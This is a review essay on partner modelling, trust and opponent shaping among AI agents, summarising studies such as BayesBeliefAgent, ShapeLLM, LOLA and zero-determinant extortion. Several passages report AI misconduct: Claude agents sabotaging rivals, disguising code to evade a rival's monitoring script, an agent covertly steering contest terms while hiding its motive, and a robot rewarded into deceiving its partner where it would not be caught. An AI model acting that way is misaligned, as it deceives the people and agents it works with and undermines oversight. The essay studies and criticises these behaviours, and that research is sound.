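An agent may correctly infer what its partner is doing and still follow a plan that no longer makes sense. Riemer and colleagues described this as the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by changing when the agent reconsiders its plan.

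BayesBeliefAgent uses a language model for planning and a separate program that estimates, by inverse planning, which job the partner is doing, such as chopping or washing dishes. When the estimate is stable and confident but the partner does something very unlikely under it, the agent stops its current task and prompts the language model for a new plan.

Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent in Overcooked-style kitchens with 12 unfamiliar partners, each with its own job preferences. They compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner that does not revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, the two systems identified the partner's job with almost equal accuracy (79% and 78%). But when ProAgent identified the job correctly, it still chose or continued an unhelpful task 41% of the time, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent.

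The effect on the score depended on the partner and the kitchen. When GPT-4o was the planner, the average score in the open kitchen rose from 732 to 1,533 with partners who preferred plating and washing, and from 549 to 1,420 with partners who preferred fetching ingredients. With partners who preferred chopping and cooking, it fell slightly, from 388 to 337. In a kitchen where neither player could make a dish alone, both systems scored close to zero. Scores also varied widely between games, with standard deviations of several hundred points in the open kitchen.

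Part of that improvement came from other differences between the two systems. Goel and colleagues measured the effect of the partner model more directly by removing parts of their own system. The table gives average scores in the open kitchen with the partners who preferred plating and washing.

| Use of the partner estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Included in the prompt and used to trigger new plans | 1,533 |
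| Used only to trigger new plans | 1,405 |
| Included only in the prompt | 1,190 |
| Not used | 1,080 |

Giving the language model an estimate of what its partner was probably doing helped a little, but using that estimate to interrupt an outdated plan helped much more. The full system outscored the version without the estimate in eight of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, though some differences were tiny.

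An agent that replanned every ten steps achieved a similar score of 1,490 in the same setting, but it made 43 new plans per game, while BayesBeliefAgent made two. Since both agents had the partner estimate in their prompts, the comparison shows only that using the estimate to time new plans saves computation. Agents trained for the game through reinforcement learning did better than BayesBeliefAgent in the two more cramped kitchens. With the ingredient-fetching partners in a ring-shaped kitchen, one of these trained agents scored 1,237 and BayesBeliefAgent scored 506. Long training on a particular game can therefore help more than adding an explicit partner model to a general-purpose planner.

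### When both agents reason about each other

If two drivers meet on a narrow road and each expects the other to hold course, both may swerve to the same side. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in a simple game. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. Each earns 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option, so the most an agent can earn is 75 points.

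The researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to build agents of three fixed orders. In the simplest version, each agent knows only what its partner chose in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An order-0 agent expects nothing to change, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0 and will switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1 and will stay with A, so it switches to B.

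Two order-1 agents both stay with A and keep failing, because each expects the other to switch. Two order-0 agents, or two order-2 agents, both switch to B and then both switch back to A, so they never choose different options. An order-0 agent fails with an order-2 agent for the same reason. The agents coordinate only when their orders differ by one, because then one switches and the other stays.

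Mu and colleagues found this pattern over 30 games for each pairing. Pairs one order apart scored 75 in every game, and all other pairs scored 0. Those other pairs still averaged 0 to 22 points when the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option over the whole game. The same problem appeared in a small, symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, where pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup. The other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, with each failure counted as the maximum of 100.

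Deeper reasoning therefore did not help or hurt in itself. An order-0 agent paired with an order-1 agent did better than two order-2 agents, but no better than an order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent. Two order-0 agents, the simplest pair, failed completely. To succeed in this game, the agents must choose different actions, which they can do without any theory of mind. If both chose at random until their choices differed, and then kept those choices, they would lose one round on average and score about 70.

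Mu and colleagues' solution is an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order. It predicts the partner's next move as if the partner were order 0, 1 or 2, tracks which predictions are right, and responds accordingly. One version always relies on the order with the best record. It scored 70 to 75 points with partners of any fixed order but 0 with a copy of itself, probably because both copies kept making the same changes at the same time. Another version chooses an order at random, favouring those with better records. Two copies of that version averaged 64 to 68 points, slightly less than they would have scored with the random strategy.

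Fixed orders matter less in more forgiving situations. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game, so that two of the three choices would work against any move, and also made the language model's output more random. The mismatched pairs then scored 35 to 66 points, and the pairs one order apart scored 47 to 74. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

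Real language-model agents don't have a fixed order, but copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once.

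### Three agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. It placed three copies of a Claude model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a fourth machine, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

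Every model Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, agreed on a truce, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide.

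| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or without a settlement |

Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces after Mythos 5, although it is not one of Anthropic's most capable "Mythos-class" models. Anthropic concluded that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Its Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and their greater skill let them use force sooner.

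Anthropic suspects that successful agents consider how other agents think and anticipate their reactions, and that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. It also suggests that an agent needs the judgement to stop and defer to a human when its instructions are ambiguous. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Anthropic compared different models, not the same model with and without the ability to model its partners. The newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways.

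Some of the sabotage also relied on predicting the other agents. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. The plan required at least a model of how the rival's software worked. So an agent can anticipate a rival's behaviour without being more inclined to make peace.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled peacefully by agreeing to hold a speed contest between the three versions and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments. This was much less destructive than the sabotage, but the agent used its understanding of the others both to reach an agreement and to shape the terms to its advantage.

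Mythos 5 also stood out in a test of whether agents share what only they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. To do well in a group, agents have to realise that the others lack their information and take seriously what the others tell them.

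This fits Anthropic's suspicion, but one model doing well on two tests is weak evidence about the cause. A better test would use the same model throughout and, in half the runs, tell each agent the others' instructions. If truces became much more common in those runs, that would suggest the agents escalate because they don't understand each other's goals. If the agents kept fighting, their readiness to abandon a task would be the more likely explanation.

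## Does it give people and machines better grounds for trust?

The agents that made peace in Anthropic's experiment had to rely on one another to keep the truce. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone who could let you down, and trustworthiness is how well that person repays it. The trust game measures trust by how much money an investor sends and trustworthiness by how much the trustee returns. A machine that makes people more trusting helps them only if it is also trustworthy. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures how far language models repay trust and warns that more trust in them does not necessarily lead to better outcomes.

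Money sent is an imperfect measure of trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some people send money even when the trustee can't return any, which looks more like generosity. Predicting what a partner will do also doesn't determine how much to trust them. In *Social Priors* (2026), language models with either prosocial or antisocial training played the trust game with a partner who had repaid them ten times. The researchers described this partner as the user of an AI assistant. Both groups expected to get about $15 back, but the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models $3.70.

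### Paying to inspect an agent first

It may be possible to run a copy of an AI agent to see what it will do, which nobody can do with a human business partner. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out when this would help. In its main example, Alice can let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. The table gives the payoffs to Alice and Bobble in thousands of dollars.

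| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice expects the AI to defect, so she walks away. Now suppose Bobble shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save $7,000 by trusting blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise:

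- If the AI defects with probability d, Alice earns 25(1 − d) − 100d by trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 by checking first. These are equal when d is 7%.
- If Alice trusts blindly with probability b and otherwise checks, Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150b by defecting. These are equal when b is 1/6, so Alice checks five times out of six.

On average, Alice earns $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both earned nothing before. If checking costs only $1,000, Alice still checks five times out of six, but the AI defects just 1% of the time. If checking costs more than $20,000, it no longer pays. Simulation makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because the old equilibrium also survives at any positive cost. If Alice is sure that the AI will defect, she has no reason to pay for a check.

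Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a general version of this result. Under a mild technical condition, if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation takes few enough resources, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can do harm. In a game of pure conflict, the simulator can gain only if the other player loses. Simulation can even hurt the simulator. In one example, the simulator would get 2 and the other player 1 without simulation. But if the other player knows it is being simulated, it can commit to a different move, and the simulator's best reply gives the simulator only 1 and the other player 2.

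When cooperation depends on a secret, both players can lose if one can predict the other's secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them will protect the money with a four-letter password. The other partner is unlikely to guess it, and a wrong guess means jail, so he leaves the money alone. If he could easily simulate how the first partner chooses the password, he would steal the money. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

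These results assume that Alice learns the AI's exact action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if she learns only how likely the AI is to cooperate. In this version, cooperation earns each side $20,000 and defection costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than 100/120, or 83.3%, of the time, so the AI's owner has no reason to offer a higher probability than that. But at 83.3% Alice only breaks even on the deal and can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't run it and walks away as before.

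This kind of simulation never helps when the AI can see Alice's move before it acts. Simulation can help if she has a more cautious option that the AI can't detect, such as one that earns her $10,000 if the AI cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. To win her full trust, the AI must then cooperate at least 88% of the time. At that rate she earns about $5,900, more than enough to cover a $2,000 simulation. A simulation that reveals only the odds also protects secrets. For example, it would show that a partner picks passwords at random without revealing the password.

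Intention inference usually gives only a probability that the agent will cooperate. Language models' outputs are also partly random, so running even a perfect copy of one may show only what the original tends to do. Such a simulation is worthless if the owner supplies fake code, or if the AI can detect that it is in a sandbox and behaves well only there.

Language-model agents respond to information about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), pairs of agents typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated more when a score showed they were more similar. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent wrote a program to play for it, and each program could read the other's code before choosing a move. The agents learned to write programs that analysed the opposing code and adapted to it.

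### Feeling understood

People can rarely inspect an AI's code, so they judge it by how it behaves towards them. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's theory of mind changes that judgement. They had 68 people make burgers in an Overcooked-style kitchen with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. In half the games, the agent regularly wrote itself a note about habits the person seemed to have, such as starting with the most urgent orders, and how to adapt to them. It wrote no such notes in the other half, and the participants didn't know which version they were playing with.

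The table shows the average of each person's best team score, by who could send messages during the game.

| Who could send messages | Agent without notes | Agent with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The notes made no significant difference to the score in any of the four groups. But after playing with the note-taking agent, people agreed more strongly, by about a third of a standard deviation, with the statement "I feel the agent understands me". They based this mostly on what the agent did, such as whether it avoided repeating their work. Most people who could send ready-made requests by clicking buttons hardly ever did. They reported that it added to their workload and hurt their performance.

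This experiment measured neither trust nor trustworthiness, though feeling understood is a plausible reason to trust someone. How much the notes improved the agent is also unclear. With a simple program as its partner, the agent averaged 136 points with notes and 115.5 without, but Zhang and colleagues ran only ten games of each kind, and scores varied enough that the difference could be due to chance. People may therefore have felt better understood by an agent that performed no better.

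Larger improvements on theory-of-mind tests don't necessarily produce even that feeling. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods that raise test scores and applied them to GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B. None reliably improved the models' help with maths, coding or editing. In simulated counselling conversations, the best methods raised GPT-4o's overall ratings by less than 3%. The two methods that involved further training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct by 3% to 7%. When 100 people chatted with the different versions and ranked their replies, they showed no consistent preference.

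Studies of robots measure trust more directly, and find that people respond strongly to signs of attention. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people gave higher trust ratings to robots that more often acknowledged their feelings or expressed understanding, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 on two trust scales. The researchers tested many correlations without adjusting for how many they tested, so some of these may be flukes. A robot can also say something like "I sense you're frustrated" without inferring much.

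*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) gave 80 people a robot that was either attentive or inattentive and either good or bad at the task, to separate the effects of attention and competence. Participants rated the attentive robots twice as warm (6.8 against 3.4). The paper's subtitle states its main finding as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", though some participants lost confidence after a mistake. If attention can make up for errors, people have a reason to trust the robot that has little to do with whether its advice is right.

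Other results are more encouraging. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot that worked out a person's priorities during a shared task gained more trust when it had started with a poor idea of them. That trust had some basis, because the robot had come closer to what the person wanted. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) describes a 2022 maze experiment by Romeo and colleagues in which a robot that imitated theory of mind made people pay more attention to how reliable its suggestions were. Their trust also matched its reliability better.

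### Rewarding a robot for its partner's trust

A robot can also use a model of its partner's trust to decide when to mislead. Yu and colleagues showed this in a simulation of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent places cards face down and either tells the truth or lies about what they are. A player then decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating, which turns the cards over. The player's robot teammate secretly has access to the correct answer and advises the player whether to make the accusation.

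The simulated player's trust in the robot rose when an accusation showed the advice was right, and fell when it showed the advice was wrong. Without an accusation, trust stayed the same. When trust was low, the player tended to do the opposite of what the robot advised.

A robot rewarded only for the team's results learned to exploit a player's distrust with reverse psychology. If the opponent was cheating, the robot advised the distrustful player not to accuse the opponent. The player made the accusation anyway and won the round, but the cards then showed that the robot had given bad advice.

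To discourage this, Yu and colleagues added the player's trust to the reward:

R = −0.1 × (change in the player's cards) + 0.1 × (change in the opponent's cards) + T

T is the robot's estimate of the player's trust, from 0 to 1, based on how often the robot's advice had proved right. One version of the robot always included T in its reward, while the final version, ToP-ToM, included it only when T was below 0.5. The table shows how often reverse psychology worked in the test games, and how often the player made the right decision when trust was low.

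| Reward | Reverse psychology, opponent cheating | Reverse psychology, opponent honest | Right decisions at low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Trust always included | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Trust included when low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

In the cases in the second column, the opponent is honest, the robot advises an accusation, and the distrustful player does nothing. The cards stay face down, so the player never finds out that the advice was bad. ToP-ToM cut the total from 3,938 cases to 1,660, but the share that the player could not discover rose from 12% to 88%.

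Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and team performance, and consider undetected reverse psychology the best policy when trust is low. But the robot had mostly stopped deceiving its partner where the partner would find out. The reward encouraged this because trust fell only when a mistake came to light. A reward for truthful advice would have discouraged both detected and undetected deception. The change also hurt the player's decisions. At low trust, the player made the right decision 42% of the time with ToP-ToM, compared with 53% with random advice. No real people took part, so it is unknown whether a human partner would react to distrust in the same way.

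### Weaker proofs of sincerity

AI may also make it harder for people to trust each other. People often have to convince someone who has good reason to doubt them, as when they apologise or apply for a job. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) call an action that does this a "mental proof" because it gives visible evidence of something in a person's mind. They argue that AI weakens such proofs by making them easy to produce.

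Some of these proofs work because they take effort. Suppose a friend's forgiveness is worth 10 units of effort to someone who values the friendship and 4 to someone who doesn't, and a thoughtful apology takes 6. Only the first person will write one, so the apology is evidence of sincerity. If a language model cuts the effort to 1, both will send one, and the apology no longer distinguishes them. But if a proof works because the task is harder for some people than for others, it can still distinguish them when an AI halves everyone's effort, because part of the difference remains.

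Other proofs work because they require knowledge. A good apology describes what happened and why it hurt, which shows that the writer understands the other person well enough to avoid doing it again. Wojtowicz and DeDeo write about generative AI in general, which saves effort mostly by writing fluently. Intention inference matters more for proofs of knowledge, because a model that can work out why someone is upset can supply the understanding that the apology is supposed to demonstrate.

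In a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, people found an apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had no such effect. But *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports that AI helped trustees in a trust game write messages that persuaded investors to send more money. The two results are compatible if people discount AI-written messages only when they know or suspect that AI wrote them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect something similar with opinions online. They think fake support can sway people until they learn how easy it is to produce, and that people then start to doubt sincere opinions too.

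Clear labels on AI-written text would preserve some of these proofs if the labels were hard to evade. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also concede that losing a signal sometimes helps, since people can waste a great deal of effort proving themselves. The loss would mainly hurt people who have no other way to establish their credibility. For example, a student from a country without a working system of qualifications could once win a professor's attention with a thoughtful email, but the professor now has less reason to believe the student wrote it.

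## Why does the same method produce cooperation in one game and exploitation in another?

Most of the agents described so far used a model of their partner to choose a good reply. If the partner is still learning, an agent can also influence what the partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. A regular customer does something similar by refusing every opening price until the shop learns to start lower. The same shaping method has led two players to cooperate in one game and left one of them with almost nothing in another.

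### Anticipating another agent's learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its average reward. With two players, player 1's average reward V1(θ1, θ2) depends on its own parameters θ1 and player 2's parameters θ2. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. It works out how V1 would change if θ1 moved slightly while θ2 stayed the same, then moves θ1 in the direction that increases V1.

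Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner called LOLA that also considers player 2's next learning step, Δθ2. It tries to raise V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its reward after player 2 has taken that step. For a small step, this is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) ≈ V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 · ∂V1/∂θ2

LOLA assumes that player 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ2 = η × ∂V2/∂θ2. Player 2's reward depends on what player 1 does, so player 1 can influence this step. LOLA therefore moves θ1 in the direction

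∂V1/∂θ1 + η × (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

A naive learner uses only ∂V1/∂θ1. In the extra term, ∂V1/∂θ2 measures how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's behaviour, and ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2 measures how far player 1 can redirect player 2's learning. The term pushes player 1 to make whatever is good for player 1 more rewarding for player 2.

Suppose Ben can give up 1 point so that Ana gains 3, and Ana can then repay him on the same terms. Ben gives with probability q and Ana repays a gift with probability p, so Ana earns q(3 − p) on average and Ben earns q(3p − 1). Both probabilities start at 0.5. If Ana is a naive learner, her gradient is −q, or −0.5, because repaying only lowers her own score. She therefore learns to repay less often. Once p falls below one third, Ben loses points on average by giving, so he learns to stop and both end up with nothing.

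If Ana uses LOLA with η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × (3 − p) × 3, or 0.75. Her total gradient is then +0.25, and she learns to repay more often because repaying teaches Ben to give. But as Ben gives more, repaying costs her more, and the two effects balance when she repays a third of his gifts and he gives 80% of the time. Ana then earns about 2.1 per round and Ben earns nothing, because her repayments only cover what he spends on giving.

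Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scored −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners defected and averaged −1.99. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.04, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner gained less than LOLA but still did better than it would have with another naive learner.

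Better knowledge of the other player increased cooperation between LOLA learners. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners that could read each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that estimated the parameters from behaviour did so about 60% of the time.

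LOLA has several weaknesses. It looks only one learning step ahead and requires knowledge of how the other player learns. When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour, because each learner acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. Foerster and colleagues also dropped a term from the full derivative, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that stable learning depends on keeping it. When one learner in a pair also accounted for the other's use of LOLA, the two averaged −1.14 and −1.17, slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA learners.

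### Extortion

A player can also extort a learner in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to build such rules, which they called zero-determinant strategies after the algebra in their proof. In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

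The table compares one extortionate rule with tit-for-tat. Both depend only on the previous round.

| What happened in the previous round | Extortioner cooperates | Tit-for-tat cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) | 100% |
| Only the other player defected | 1/2 (50%) | 0% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 (27%) | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% |

The extortionate rule guarantees that, in the long run,

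extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (other player's score − 1)

The extortioner thus gains three times as much over mutual defection as the other player does, whatever the other player tries. This works because, in all four rows, the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating equals (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1), divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability drops from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. Both payoffs are 3, so the payoff expression is (3 − 1) − 3 × (3 − 1) = −4. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes average zero. The payoff expression must then average zero too, which gives the equation above.

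The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then averages 3.73 and the other player 1.91, whereas both would get 3 from steady mutual cooperation. A player who adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score tends to give in, as it did in every simulation Press and Dyson ran. Replacing the factor of 3 with 1 makes the two players' scores equal, and tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, is one of the rules that do this. Extortion and tit-for-tat therefore follow from the same equation and differ only in how large a share the player demands.

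The extortioner doesn't need theory of mind because, as Press and Dyson point out, she can set her rule and then stop paying attention. The other player may benefit from theory of mind, because a player who realises that the extortioner could change her rule may refuse to cooperate until she offers a fairer split. Refusing hurts both players, and it won't get a fairer split if she has stopped paying attention.

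Extortion also works badly between extortioners. If each of two players demands three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only when each player scores 1, the same as under mutual defection. This helps explain why extortion doesn't take over when strategies compete and spread through a population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reached this conclusion soon after Press and Dyson's paper, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* cites later work that agrees.

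People do give in to extortion, at least in the laboratory. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous rules. When the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about equally with both kinds of program.

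### Shaping without knowing how the other player learns

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed LOLA's need to know the other player's learning method. Their agent, M-FOS, treats a whole series of games as one larger game:

1. M-FOS picks a strategy and plays one full game with it.
2. The other player learns from that game in whatever way it normally does.
3. M-FOS looks at what happened and picks a strategy for the next game.
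4. After many games, M-FOS adjusts how it picks strategies so as to raise its total reward over the series.

Because M-FOS maximises its total payoff across games, it can accept a loss in early games if the other player's learning makes up for it later. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort naive learners without being taught to, and it also learned to exploit LOLA. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as earning more than mutual cooperation would yield against every other kind of learner, and as playing something close to tit-for-tat against another M-FOS agent. The tit-for-tat result depended partly on the training schedule. Training two M-FOS agents together is unstable, so Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

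M-FOS needs one system to play the game and another to choose its strategy. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), does both with a single recurrent network (a network with a running memory). The network keeps its memory from one game to the next, so it can track how the other player changes.

### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts these methods to language models. Its algorithm, ShapeLLM, replaces the running memory with text. Before each move, the shaper's prompt includes what both players did in the previous round and how often each combination of moves has occurred.

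Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by replying with a single letter. The opponent was a naive learner that updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The shaper updated its parameters only after five games, so its training covered several of the opponent's learning steps. After training, Garcia Segura and colleagues had each pair play 100 games.

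Four of the five games appeared earlier, though some payoffs differ here. The fifth is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if both go straight, they lose 5 each. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, raising it from 3 to 6.

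The table gives average payoffs per round. In the last two columns, the shaper's payoff comes first.

| Game | Two naive learners | Best possible outcome for the shaper | Result with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 4, 0 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 1, −1 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 3, 1 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 4, 4 | 3.96, 3.96 |
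| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 6, 3 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the original prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often, then cut back sharply. For a while it still cooperated often enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly shifted to defecting almost every time. The opponent finished with 0.10 per round, though it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. This is worse than extortion, which leaves the victim some reason to cooperate. The result therefore depended on the opponent failing to find a much better strategy within the training time.

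In chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early on and forced the opponent to swerve. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper gained simply by having more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of all the outcomes in the current game, but did not train it across the opponent's learning steps. Both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies. In chicken, the informed player seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to the opponent's 1.38. But when they changed the letters for the opponent's moves, which changed its initial habits, the informed player earned 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. Extra information about past moves was therefore not enough to shape the opponent.

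### What decided who gained

In all five games, the shaper came within about 2% of its highest possible payoff. The opponent got roughly what the payoff table gives it when the shaper does best, which is almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma and the maximum in the stag hunt. Given that the shaper would succeed, the payoff table alone was enough to predict the opponent's result.

The two versions of the prisoner's dilemma give the clearest evidence for this. The opponent had the same payoffs and the same way of learning in both, but changing one number in the shaper's payoffs raised the opponent's result from 0.10 to 2.86. Without shaping, the change made no difference, because two naive learners with the modified payoffs still defected and earned 1.00 each. Shaping gave the agent influence over its opponent, and the agent's reward determined how it used that influence. (Some training settings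 also differed between the two versions, but they are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.)

The game itself affects whether the method produces cooperation or exploitation. In the stag hunt, the shaper pursued only its own payoff, as it did in the original prisoner's dilemma, but its best outcome required the opponent to do well too.

A reward that includes the other player's payoff doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperated while the opponent defected and took the larger payoff.

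These results come from a very small model playing simple two-choice games, where each move was a single letter. The agents couldn't bargain, threaten or lie, and they didn't reason in writing before choosing. The method also needs an opponent that keeps updating its parameters from its games with the shaper. Most language models in use don't learn this way from each conversation, although a company may later train a model on records of the model's behavior.

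### Larger models and adaptation within a game

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used somewhat larger models that could also talk to each other. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. After exchanging messages, they propose a division. They earn the most in total if they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Both can benefit from this because each holds the winning hand about half the time.

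Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins. Piche and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that avoids LOLA's compute-heavy calculations. The method strengthens actions that help the other player if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and weakens them if those rounds have gone badly. The table shows average payoffs per round for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B.

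| Pair | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 each |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 each |
| Sum-trained agent with own-reward agent | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent with own-reward agent | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with sum-trained agent | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and mostly stopped cooperating with greedy partners, but they took somewhat more than their share from partners who always cooperated. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the method was less reliable than it appears from the averages. A test on another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed completely when the model's outputs became malformed.

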